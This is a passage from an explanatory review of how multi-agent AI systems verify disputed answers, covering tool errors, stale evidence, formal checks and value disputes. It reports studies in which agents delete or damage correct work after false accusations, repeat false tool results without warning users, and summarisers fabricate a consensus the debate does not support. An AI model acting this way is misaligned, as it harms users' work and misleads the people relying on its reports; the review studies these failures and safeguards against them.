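With Claude Opus 4.8, the resolver alone added 4.7 points to the score of a single rollout, and the challenger alone added 3.0. Together they added 6.5, less than the sum of 7.7, so their gains partly overlap. This is possibly in part because the resolver-only and challenger-only versions both include the adjudicator, which can choose a better rollout and correct some of the same mistakes whichever investigation it reads.

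The resolver's advantage over the challenger depended on the task. On APEX-Agents, where rollouts often disagreed, Opus scored 44.6 with the resolver and 39.3 with the challenger. On JobBench, which covers 35 office occupations, the scores were 46.3 and 46.1. The researchers attribute the smaller gap on JobBench to shared mistakes, such as wrong units and missing requirements, which make up more of the errors there.

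The general verifier achieved more than half of the full gain with either model. Without its skills, VeriHarness was only 0.6 or 0.7 points better than the general verifier. Adding the skills raised the average by more than 2 points, so they accounted for most of the advantage over a verifier with the same tools. One skill for written answers, for example, is an instruction for the challenger to look for relevant documents that no rollout opened.

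In a separate test, the verifier had to return one of the ten rollouts unchanged. The rollout that Opus selected scored 6.1 points above the average rollout on the 262 APEX-Agents tasks where the rollouts disagreed, and 0.6 points above it on the 154 where they agreed. The second figure is not a fair measure of the challenger, because if all ten rollouts contain the same mistake, selecting a different one cannot correct it. The challenger's findings can then improve the result only if the system is allowed to revise the answer.

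### Why the challenger missed shared errors

On APEX-Agents, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten rollouts got right, but it approved some that all ten got wrong. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step. For example, if every rollout correctly adds up a company's sales for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but then calculates growth from 2024 when the task asks for growth from 2023, a challenger that recomputes only the three totals will miss the error.

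A disagreement would have drawn attention to the growth figure. Without one, the challenger has to guess where a mistake might be, and because it is the same model as the agents, it tends to stop checking where they did.

Skills can direct the challenger to places it would otherwise ignore. Zhang and colleagues had Opus write new skills after reading graded failures, then tested them on other tasks. The new skills raised the score by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on a spreadsheet benchmark when Opus started with no skills, and by 6.8 and 3.7 points when it started with skills that people had written. Skill libraries from separate runs on the two benchmarks both included a warning not to treat a recomputation that matches the rollouts as confirmation. This method needs tasks with known answers, because the model has to learn which agreed claims were wrong.

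### The tool, the trigger or neither

Researchers can test a tool's effect by removing its results and keeping everything else the same. In such a test, DART's score on A-OKVQA dropped from 68.9% to 65.7%, and the comparison of Tool-MAD with and without search is another example. Testing the trigger requires keeping the tool and changing when it runs, for instance by having DART call its tools on every question or on the same number of questions chosen at random. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested neither version.

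The DART paper compares DART with two older systems, ViperGPT and Chameleon, which plan their tool calls from the question before any agent has answered. They scored 49.9% and 47.5% on A-OKVQA, lower than each of DART's three agents working alone, so the comparison shows little about how well those agents would do if they used tools on every question.

Better evidence can also help without disagreement as a trigger. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge chooses among five rollouts of a computer task whether or not they disagree. Its choices were harmful or close to random until it received direct evidence of the result, such as the values and formulas in the finished spreadsheet. With that evidence, they improved the results. The judge had no tools of its own, so the gain came from what the system showed it.

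The experiments on VeriHarness come closest to testing a trigger. The version with only the resolver investigates disputed claims but not agreed ones, as a disagreement trigger would. Adding the challenger, which examines agreed claims, raised the average by 1.9 points with Gemini and 1.8 with Opus. These gains roughly estimate the accuracy a trigger loses by ignoring agreed claims.

The published costs suggest that triggering verification only on disagreement would save little. About 26,000 rollouts cost over $100,000, or roughly $40 for the ten rollouts of each task. Choosing the best rollout added $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and revising it brought the added cost to about three times those amounts. On average, even removing the whole verification stage would reduce spending by only about a sixth. With two rollouts per task instead of ten, verification would account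 for about half of the cost, and a trigger could save much more.

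## When the tool is wrong or misread

An external check can also settle a dispute wrongly. On the furniture invoice, agent A correctly read the price of a chair as €112.00 and agent B misread it as €122.00. A check could favour agent B in four ways:

| What goes wrong | How it could happen on the invoice |
|---|---|
| The tool returns a false result | The program that reads the file mistakes a blurred 1 for a 2 and returns €122.00. |
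| The evidence is out of date or irrelevant | The tool opens an earlier draft of the invoice, in which the chair cost €122.00. |
| The verifier asks the wrong question | The verifier looks up the price of an office chair, but the company ordered dining chairs. |
| The verifier misreads a correct result | The tool returns a price list, and the verifier copies the figure from the line below the chair. |

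All four can happen by accident. Each leaves the system with a wrong total and a record that appears to support it.

### False results that look normal

A wrong value in the expected format is harder to notice than a crash or timeout, which usually produces an error message. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) measured how often agents accept such values. They gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and tools for the calculations. In half the trials, hidden software tried to replace one tool result with a plausible wrong one, for instance by changing a number or leaving out one of an equation's two solutions. If the model called the tool again, it got the right value.

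The researchers compared four arrangements:

- **No check:** the model submits its answer.
- **Mandatory review:** after the model submits an answer, a prompt tells it to check its reasoning and tool use, then submit again.
- **Optional fresh reviewer:** the model can ask a new copy of itself to check a result. The copy sees the problem and the result but not the reasoning.
- **Optional structural check:** the model can test a result with a different operation, such as substituting a solution back into the equation.

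The table shows how many final answers were right in trials where the model received a false result.

| Arrangement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| Mandatory review | 28 of 28 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| Optional structural check | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

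With accurate tools and no check, both models got every graded problem right, so the false results probably caused all 13 errors in the first row.

The optional checks helped little because the models rarely used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 trials and the structural check in 19 of 55. When they called one, the final answer was right in 25 of 26 trials, but they may have called it mainly when the error was easy to spot.

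In one trial, Haiku had to integrate 4*x*<sup>2</sup> from 1 to 3. The correct answer is 104/3, or about 34.7, but the tool returned 156/5, or 31.2. Haiku submitted 156/5 when it had no check and again when it could have used the fresh reviewer. In the mandatory review, it worked out the integral by hand, found that its result differed from the tool's and corrected its answer.

The perfect score for mandatory review probably overstates what a review can do. In 11 of the 55 trials, the model repeated the same call and received the right value, which a tool that is always wrong would not have returned. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools, whereas a verifier often needs a tool because the agents can't settle the question themselves. The review did little harm, however. Each model wrongly distrusted a correct result in 1 of 31 trials, with no loss of accuracy.

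In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three kinds of altered tool result. The table shows how often the false content reached the final answer, first on all questions and then on those the model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
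| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. Searching again was unlikely to help, because the researchers had assigned one false answer to each question and could insert it into the results of every search.

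Models often repeated a tool's error even after noticing a problem. When two Qwen reasoning models gave a wrong number from the code interpreter, they had noted a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases. In most of these cases, the reasoning also contained the right number. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user.

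Agents are much better at noticing errors that a tool reports than wrong values that look plausible. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also flagged a problem in 26.8% of trials where the researcher had introduced no fault, though some of these trials contained genuine errors. Telling the models in the prompt to check each result made no measurable difference. The review in *When Tools Lie* was a separate step after the first answer, which may partly explain why it worked better.

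Reasoning models are not reliably more careful. In Kraishan's tests, they detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary versions of the same models. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen models repeated the most plausible false results less often when they reasoned first.

### Evidence about another time or thing

A tool can work correctly and still return evidence that doesn't answer the question. Jeong and colleagues describe a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers that was labelled as supported in their benchmark. Tool-MAD's web search found that the chief had recently died, which seemed to refute the claim. The label reflected the facts at an earlier date, when the claim was still true.

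The right answer depends on why someone is asking. A person who wants to contact the chief needs the newer information, while someone checking an old news article needs to know who was chief when it appeared. Adding a date to the question would resolve the ambiguity, which a better search engine could not do. Measuring these systems is also a problem, because a benchmark with old labels counts an up-to-date answer as an error.

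Even a company's own database can be out of date, because large databases often keep several copies of their data and an update takes time to reach them all. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes how an agent that checks its own action too soon can read an old copy and conclude that the action failed. If the action was a payment, the agent might then pay twice.

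Evidence can also be up to date but about the wrong thing. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) studies tool calls that succeed but return misleading data, such as an amount that belongs to a different entity. Suppose a verifier looks up what one supplier charged and the database returns another supplier's total. Checking that the amount is positive and within the usual range would not reveal the mistake. The verifier needs evidence that links the amount to the right supplier, such as the name and invoice number in the same record.

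### The wrong question

A poorly worded query can make a good source look unhelpful, as happened at first with Mel Ott's batting record. In a similar case from Jeong and colleagues, a query about the ownership history of the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian* returned only part of the answer. Asking how Guardian Media Limited was related to the company ANSA McAL revealed the chain of ownership. The agents had several rounds of debate in which to improve the query. A verifier that searches only once would have had to decide from incomplete results.

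A check can also test too little. Suppose an agent has to enter an invoice in a database. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a verifier that tests only whether the row exists will approve a row with a missing amount. It should also compare the invoice number and the amount with the intended values.

This mistake is especially easy to miss when the check is a mathematical proof. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that can prove a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches what people wanted. If a clinical trial accepts patients aged 18 or over, but both the specification and the program say "under 18", the proof will succeed and the program will reject every eligible patient.

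In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested this risk with the numerical entry requirements of clinical trials. One agent, the specifier, translated a trial's requirements into a Dafny condition. Another, the implementer, wrote a program to decide who was eligible. The verifier then checked whether the program always gave the same result as the condition.

At first, both agents received the same list of requirements extracted from the text. The check passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but an error in the list would have affected both agents. Maji then had each agent read the original text separately. The implementer saw the names and types of the specifier's variables but not the specifier's numbers. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, the check passed for only 54 of 91 documents (59.3%). In one case from the wider study, one agent wrote that patients must be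 at least 18 and the other that they must be under 18.

The instructions may have caused some of these disagreements, because they told the specifier to read literally and the implementer to consider the trial's intent. The check also passed less often when documents had more numerical conditions, falling from 79% of documents with one to three conditions to 15% of those with eight or more.

Even among the documents that passed, some results meant little:

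- One implementer found no numerical limits in the text, so its program simply called the specifier's condition. The two would have matched whatever the condition said.
- One condition was impossible for any patient to satisfy. A program that rejects everyone would match such a condition.
- In one document, the agents used different names for the same measure of sleep apnoea. The only measure they both named was body mass index, so the agreement told Maji little about the other requirements.

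Maji caught the first case by searching the programs for direct calls to the condition. Mutation testing caught the second. It makes small changes to a specification, such as moving a limit or reversing a comparison, and tests whether the verifier rejects the altered versions. If the verifier accepts one, the original check was too weak to detect that change.

Neither method would catch a misreading that both agents share. Maji also had no correct translations to compare against, so the study measures how often the agents agreed rather than how often they were right. A formal check is therefore most useful after someone has confirmed that the specification matches the original text.

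### A correct result, misread

A verifier sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from a result even when the tool and the question are both fine. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent has correctly rebuilt the index of a media catalogue, but an error log seems to show that other programs can't read it. The log is accurate, but its entries predate the rebuild, so they can't be evidence against the new index. An agent that overlooks the dates may delete the new index and restore the outdated one.

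One benchmark of false accusations has 365 tasks. In each task, the agent starts with correct work that it inherited or just completed. Then a message, a file or the agent's own notes wrongly suggest that this work caused a problem. The agent can find records that support the work, but it can't reach the fact that would settle the matter, which may be on another company's system, for example. The best response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

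The researchers tested 14 models in Claude Code, a program for running coding agents. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.1%. Models sometimes damaged the work even after finding the supporting evidence. Claude Opus 5 caused damage in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had cited the relevant evidence first. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website had no replacement for its security certificate, but still removed the link to the certificate and cut off the site's secure connections.

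A verifier that wrongly objects to an answer puts an agent in a position similar to the one Mao and colleagues studied, although they did not test verifiers. If the agent defers to the objection, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The risk may be greater if the agent regards the verifier as an authority, since accusations from authority figures did the most harm of any type of pressure in the study. A verifier should therefore send its evidence with any objection. It is also safer to have a separate model decide whether the evidence justifies a change, as *VeriEvol* does.

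However, every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would never have damaged correct work. A verifier's objections are often right, and agents need to act on those. A fair test would include both valid and false accusations.

### Trusting the tool over the agents

Sivakumaran and colleagues write that they told the agents in DART to assume the tool is correct whenever an agent and a tool conflict. The published prompt is milder, telling agents to treat tool results as factual "unless you truly notice something wrong". But the prompt for the model that chooses the tools describes some of them as infallible. For example, it says the object finder will find any object in the image and otherwise return nothing. Under that description, a missed object looks like proof that the object isn't there.

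Trusting the tool helps if it is more accurate than the agents on the point in dispute. Suppose agents A and B read a price as €112.00, while agent C and a text reader both read it as €122.00. Each agent is right with probability *a* and the tool with probability *t*. If their errors are independent, the two prices were equally likely beforehand, and any two wrong readings are equally likely to match, the odds in favour of the tool's answer are

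*t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *a*)/*a*.

If the tool is right 95% of the time and each agent 90%, the odds that the tool's answer is right are 19 × 1/9, or about 2.1 to 1, which is a probability of 68%. If the tool is right only 85% of the time, the probability falls to 39%, and the system should follow the majority. If A and B are copies of one model, their agreement is weaker evidence, so there is more reason to trust the tool. The accuracy figures should come from cases like the one in dispute, because a tool that reads clear print well may fail on the blurred text that made the agents disagree.

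In DART, one false reading can influence every later step. Suppose the text reader had misread "M-F" on the parking meter as "M-Su". All three agents would have received the false text, and the one that had correctly answered "weekends" would have got a low agreement score. The model that picks the final answer would then have received the same text and score, and perhaps three matching answers. Those matching answers would add no evidence, since all three would rely on the same reading.

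The agreement scores were also a poor measure of how likely an answer was to be right. Their average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.49, compared with 0.39 for the agents' self-reported confidence. Still, removing the scores reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. The overall gain from DART's tools is a net figure, so the tools may also have turned some right answers wrong.

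Agents may not need to be told to trust tools. In six models that Yang and colleagues tested, false numbers from a code interpreter reached the final answer 40.2% of the time. When the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt, this happened only 1.8% of the time. The two setups differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call the tool, but the gap suggests that models give tool results special weight. Telling agents what the tool does well and where it tends to fail would be more useful than telling them to trust it.

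### Safeguards

One safeguard is to use a second tool that is unlikely to fail in the same way. If two tools are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. In 9.5% of cases exactly one is wrong, and their conflict reveals the problem. But two search engines can return the same mistaken article, and two programs can read the same outdated file. Repeating a call helps only if the fault is temporary. For a calculation, a better second check is a different operation, such as substituting the solution back into the equation. The system should run the second check automatically, because the models in *When Tools Lie* rarely chose to run one.

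Instructions can partly help. Yang and colleagues told six models to investigate conflicting results with further tool calls. This reduced how often the models repeated false results from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare search results with their existing knowledge reduced the rate for search to 67.6%, but it also reduced accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

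Requiring evidence before a change is another option. Mao and colleagues tested three versions of this safeguard with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage to correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| An instruction to find new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| Software that blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms | 11.9% |
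| The same block, active only when the agent seems to accept blame or ignore evidence | 10.8% |

A verifier can do the equivalent by quoting the result it relies on and recording its source, its date and what it refers to. This would expose the old entries in the error log or an amount from the wrong supplier, but not a false tool result, because the verifier would quote that result accurately.

When the evidence is still doubtful, the system can leave the claim open. Mansoor and colleagues' verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". If it can't tell whether an action succeeded, the system waits and checks again before deciding whether to repeat it. A system that settles disputes could apply the same rule in software by marking a claim as unresolved whenever two tools conflict or the source has the wrong date. Relying on the agents to report such conflicts is riskier, since they rarely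 did so in Yang and colleagues' tests.

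## Disputes that evidence cannot settle

Sometimes two agents agree on all the evidence and still give different answers. They may disagree about what the question means, how a rule applies or which of two goals matters more. A trigger that compares answers activates the verifier in these cases too, although no tool result could resolve the disagreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a shop promises to "refund unused items returned within 30 days", and a manager asks two agents whether to refund a lamp. They could disagree in four ways:

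| What they disagree about | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Did the lamp come back on day 28 or day 33? | The delivery record |
| The meaning of the question | Does "refund" include store credit or only cash? | The manager who asked |
| How a standard applies | Is a lamp "unused" if the customer switched it on once? | Past rulings, or whoever is responsible for the policy |
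| Which value should weigh more | Should the shop make an exception for a loyal customer or treat everyone alike? | Someone with the authority to choose |

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a similar distinction from the study of debate. It separates propositions of fact, which evidence or logic could in principle settle, from propositions of value, where the dispute is about the criteria for judging something.

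The wording of a dispute can hide whether it is about facts or about what a word means. One test is to ban the disputed word and have both agents restate their positions. If they disagree about whether a lamp is "unused", both might say, without that word, that the customer switched it on once, which leaves no fact to check. If one says "once" and the other says "every evening for a week", they disagree about what happened. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Verbal Disputes* that this method either dissolves a disagreement or reduces it to a more basic one.

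Many apparent conflicts of fact concern definitions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a model sorted 402 conflicts between sources by cause. Differences in scope, definition or measurement method accounted for 69% of them, and direct disagreements between reports for 23%. The collection focuses on obscure topics where sources diverge, so the mix may differ for other subjects.

Evidence may also settle a smaller share of disputes as models improve. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studied agents that planned moves on a grid together. The odds of a factual disagreement were about 41% lower when the agent that started was a strong model, but disagreements about strategy or how to describe positions became more common as capability rose. Those disagreements are also harder to identify. Two models that graded the conversations agreed fairly well on whether a factual dispute had occurred (a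 kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on disputes about strategy or description (0.48).

### A request, a moderation decision and a forecast

Real disputes often mix these kinds. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks for a "later" flight. An agent that only uses tools finds the reservation and the available flights, but it has to guess what "later" means and books the wrong one. An agent that only asks questions learns the preference but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. The successful agent asks about the preference and uses tools for everything else.

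Content moderation is harder because the person who wrote a post can't settle whether it should stay up. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, give the example of a post saying that "these people" have "completely lost touch with reality" and are "destroying everything we built". All the agents identified the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context, but those told to focus on harm and community norms recommended removing the post, while those told to focus on free expression and the law recommended keeping it.

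The disagreement could come from a conflict between protecting a group and protecting political speech. It could also come from missing context, since the post alone doesn't identify "these people" and the rest of the conversation might. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

A forecast concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Kocurek's *Modeling Metadisputes* distinguishes disputes that would end if everyone had all the facts from those that would persist. Suppose agent A gives a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver 40 desks by 1 March, and agent B gives 40%. Their dispute would end if they knew whether the desks will arrive on time, but a verifier can check only present evidence, such as whether the desks have left the factory. That evidence might bring the estimates closer without showing which is right.

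Even the outcome is weak evidence of which agent made the better forecast. If A's forecast of 70% and the other agent's 40% seemed equally credible beforehand and the desks arrive on time, the probability that A's was the better one rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. Comparing the agents' accuracy takes many forecasts. Until those are available, the system can report both probabilities and the reasons they differ.

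### Why a tie-breaking check can mislead

Suppose the verifier searches the moderated post for the name of an ethnic or religious group and finds none. The system then reports that it has verified the decision to keep the post. The search result is correct, but all the agents had already read the post and could see that it named no such group. They disagreed about whether to allow degrading language about an unnamed group.

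Because both sides expected this result, it should not change the odds between their answers. A system that must always choose a winner will still treat it as support for one side. That choice is no better informed than a coin toss, but it is easier to mistake for one based on evidence.

The harm goes beyond a single decision. A reader who sees a cited source has less reason to ask for a review. If the verifier runs the same search on every similar post, the platform also adopts a policy in favour of free expression that nobody chose.

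Models sometimes present contested questions as settled, though no experiment here measures how often tool checks cause this. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label why the search results for 458 queries conflicted, then tested whether models responded appropriately. For contested questions, the expected response was a neutral summary of the competing views. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one 36.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 87.9% of the time when the prompt named the kind of conflict. Its errors with the ordinary prompt included presenting a single view or leaning heavily towards one.

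The size of the problem is uncertain. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test on 406 of the queries using the same model with its extra reasoning switched off. The rates were 82.4% with an ordinary prompt and 97.1% when the prompt named the conflict. They attribute the smaller overall gain partly to a more lenient judge. Both studies found that knowing the kind of conflict improved the response.

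### Finding the factual part

Many apparent value disputes contain a factual disagreement. Two people may disagree about a universal basic income because one expects it to make people stop working and the other doesn't. If a verifier classifies the whole dispute as one of values, it will miss evidence that could change someone's mind.

Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), in *TruthSplit*, describe a system that helps users separate these parts. It extracts an argument's claims and premises, which stay the same throughout, then has a language model assess them from up to three political worldviews. It sorts the resulting differences into four groups:

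- **Value conflicts**, such as liberty against equality.
- **Definition differences**, such as whether "freedom" means the absence of coercion or the ability to flourish.
- **Assumption gaps**, where the sides rely on different beliefs about the facts or about what is right.
- **Priority differences**, where both sides share the same values but rank them differently.

A verifier could test the factual beliefs in the assumption gaps. The evaluation, with 3 philosophy students and 52 other participants, tested how usable and understandable the system was, but not whether it sorted the differences correctly. Describing the worldviews was also contentious. When the three students rated how important various issues were to each worldview on a ten-point scale, their ratings differed by at least five points in 39% of cases.

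A simpler way to find the factual part is to ask each agent, before running a check, what it would decide after each possible result. For the moderated post, the answers might look like this:

| If the conversation shows that "these people" are... | Agent focused on harm | Agent focused on free expression |
|---|---|---|
| a religious minority | Remove | Remove |
| the governing party | Remove | Keep |

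The conversation is worth reading here because one possible result would end the dispute. The other would leave a choice between values, and the system should report it as one. If both agents would keep their answers whatever the conversation showed, reading it could not settle the dispute. A model may predict its own decisions badly, so the system should also show each agent the actual result separately and check whether its answer changes.

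Enough evidence will not always bring agreement. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) criticises the popular view that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts. A system therefore needs a way to finish when agents agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about what to do.

### Comparing reasons as well as conclusions

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose sorting cases by whether the agents reach the same conclusion and whether they give similar reasons. If agents describe a post the same way but decide differently, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, so a person should decide. If their descriptions differ too, they may have understood the post differently, so the system should look for more context.

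In both papers, five copies of one model judge each post, with instructions that emphasise harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Software converts each written justification into an embedding and measures the average similarity between the embeddings. The larger test, in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used 1,000 English posts from a hate-speech collection that keeps individual people's ratings. Agents counted as agreeing if at least four of the five reached the same decision.

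| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Default action | Posts | Human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | Decide automatically | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | Refer to a person | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak then tested how well the scheme identified the quarter of posts that divided people most. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were among the most divisive with the share of the most divisive posts that were flagged, was 0.59. The split in the agents' votes alone scored 0.50, and the difference between their reasons alone scored 0.51. A classifier trained on 200 labelled posts scored 0.56. Results were similar with two other models.

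The score depended on giving the agents different instructions. It fell to 0.50 when all five prompts were identical, slightly below the score for the difference in reasons alone, and to 0.53 when only the agent focused on harm was removed. Whoever chooses the perspectives therefore influences which posts reach a person.

The results offer less support for the four default actions. People disagreed almost as much about posts in the "look for more context" group as about those in the "refer to a person" group. In an earlier test on 600 posts, the two groups' averages were even closer, at 0.75 and 0.78. People also disagreed considerably about the posts the scheme treats as easiest, those on which the agents agreed for similar reasons, though this group was small.

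The earlier test also did not evaluate referral as the scheme defines it. Its rule flagged 84.5% of the most divisive posts, which made up about a third of the 600, so it must have flagged around 170 of them. Only 76 posts had similar reasons and different decisions, so the rule must also have flagged posts from other groups.

As with SELENE, comparing embeddings can miss a real conflict between similar explanations. The scheme is better suited to choosing which posts a person should see than to diagnosing why agents disagree.

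### Asking the user or checking the world

Li and colleagues examined 19,022 decisions that involved uncertainty in simulated customer-service conversations, to find out where the missing information was. In 89.1% of them, the agent could resolve the uncertainty from tools, company policy, calculation or the conversation so far. The other 10.9% depended on what the user wanted. In 645 cases, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

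Their system, PROUR, generates several readings of the user's goal and estimates what the agent would do next under each. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the set of probabilities for the next action under reading *k*, and *p̄* is the average over all *K* readings, then

uncertainty about the user = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p<sub>k</sub>*)

uncertainty about the world = (1/*K*) Σ *H*(*p<sub>k</sub>*),

where *H* is entropy. The first quantity is high when different readings lead to different actions. The second is high when the agent would still be unsure even if it knew the right reading.

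| Situation | If "later" means today | If "later" means this week | About the user | About the world | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | Book the 18:00 flight (100%) | Book Thursday's flight (100%) | 1 bit | 0 bits | Ask the user |
| The fare rules are unclear | Change the ticket (50%) or refuse (50%) | Change the ticket (50%) or refuse (50%) | 0 bits | 1 bit | Check the rules |

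If both quantities are high, PROUR asks the user first, because the answer may determine which fact needs checking. If both are low, the agent acts.

The table shows each version's completion rate on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Every version used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the agent.

| Version | Retail | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
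| Extra questions to the user only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Extra checks only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A model chooses between them from a prompt | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Extra checks alone did slightly worse than no extra help on the retail tasks but matched PROUR on the airline tasks. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PROUR raised the average from 37.1% to 48.2%. On 240 labelled airline decisions, PROUR chose between asking, checking and acting more accurately than the prompted model, with an average F1 score of 74% versus 54%. A language model that knew the goal played the user in these tests, and real people may give less helpful answers.

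PROUR analyses one agent's uncertainty at every step, which takes about 30 model calls each time. A multi-agent system could run a similar analysis only when its agents disagree. It would list the possible readings of the question and have every agent answer under each one. If the agents agree under every reading but the answer differs between readings, the system should ask the user which reading they meant. If the agents still disagree under a given reading, the system should look for a fact to check. If no such fact exists, it needs another way to finish, because PROUR has no separate category for disputes about values.

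### Ask, abstain, report both or refer

The right outcome depends on who can resolve the dispute and whether someone has to act on the answer.

| Outcome | When it fits | When it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The dispute depends on the user's meaning or preference | A tool could find the answer, or the decision affects other people's rights |
| Report both answers | The user can choose between them or use both | The system must take a single action |
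| Refer to a person | Someone must decide, and a particular person has the authority or expertise | There are too many cases for people to review, and mistakes do little harm |
| Abstain | Neither answer is reliable enough to use, and waiting is acceptable | Doing nothing is itself a decision, such as leaving a post online |

Reporting both answers needs care because it can make a factual error look like a legitimate opinion. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, a response to a question about how many people have visited the International Space Station presented 258 and "over 260" as competing claims, although the lower figure was out of date. By contrast, the question of which airport is biggest has several correct answers. King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia covers the most land, while Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks sources by quality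 for factual conflicts, prefers recent sources when the facts have changed, and presents every view with its source when opinions differ.

These rules work only if the system identifies the kind of conflict correctly. The best model that Khatri and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so for 70.0% of queries. All 11 specialised classifiers in the study did worse when the task was broken into yes-or-no questions. One labelled 89 of 102 contested questions as having compatible answers, which would lead a system to merge opposing views into one.

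It is also unclear how much a predicted label helps. By one judge model's ratings, appropriate responses rose from 87.9% to 91.6% when the prompt included Gemini 2.5 Flash's prediction. By another's, they fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, which could be due to chance. Correct labels helped by both judges' ratings. A system should therefore tell the user how it has interpreted a dispute, so that the user can correct it.

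Referral should also depend on the consequences of a mistake. Wawer and Chudziak let other rules override their default actions. High risk or a legal requirement sends a case to a person even if the agents agree. In a low-risk case where referral would be expensive, the system can decide and keep the competing explanations. The person who receives a case needs to know which facts the checks have established and what choice remains. With the refund, the system could report that the customer returned the lamp on day 28 after switching it on once, then ask whether that counts as "unused".

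### Blocking a false consensus

A system can find an unresolved dispute and still leave it out of the final report. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, studied this in a simulated crisis committee whose members argued over a fixed budget and sometimes received conflicting data. The model that summarised each debate had instructions to produce a consensus and no option to report that there was none. It often invented a compromise that the debate did not support.

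Their Active Provenance Gate checks the summary before publication. A stronger model compares each sentence with the debate record and the documents that the agents used. The summary passes if the record supports at least 95% of its sentences, so a summary with fewer than 20 sentences fails if even one is unsupported. If the summary fails, the first model removes or rewrites the unsupported sentences, up to three times. If it still fails, the system publishes a "divergence report" that lists the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

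The table gives the results from 90 simulated debates.

| | Severe conflict | Mild conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences supported in the first summary | 28.8% | 18.3% |
| Sentences supported after corrections | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Debates that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

Corrections more than doubled the share of supported sentences, but most summaries still failed. The gate detects unsupported sentences, which a summariser can write even when the agents agree. The high rate of divergence reports under mild conflict suggests that the gate does not detect disagreement specifically. Letting the summariser say there was no consensus might have prevented some failures, but the experiment did not test this.

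The choice of checker mattered greatly. When the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote and checked the summaries, it wrongly approved unsupported compromises 85.6% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, the gate rejected 63.3% of the summaries of irreconcilable debates. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge a risk of circularity, because the model that enforces the standard also measures whether the summaries meet it. They had not yet compared its judgements with people's.

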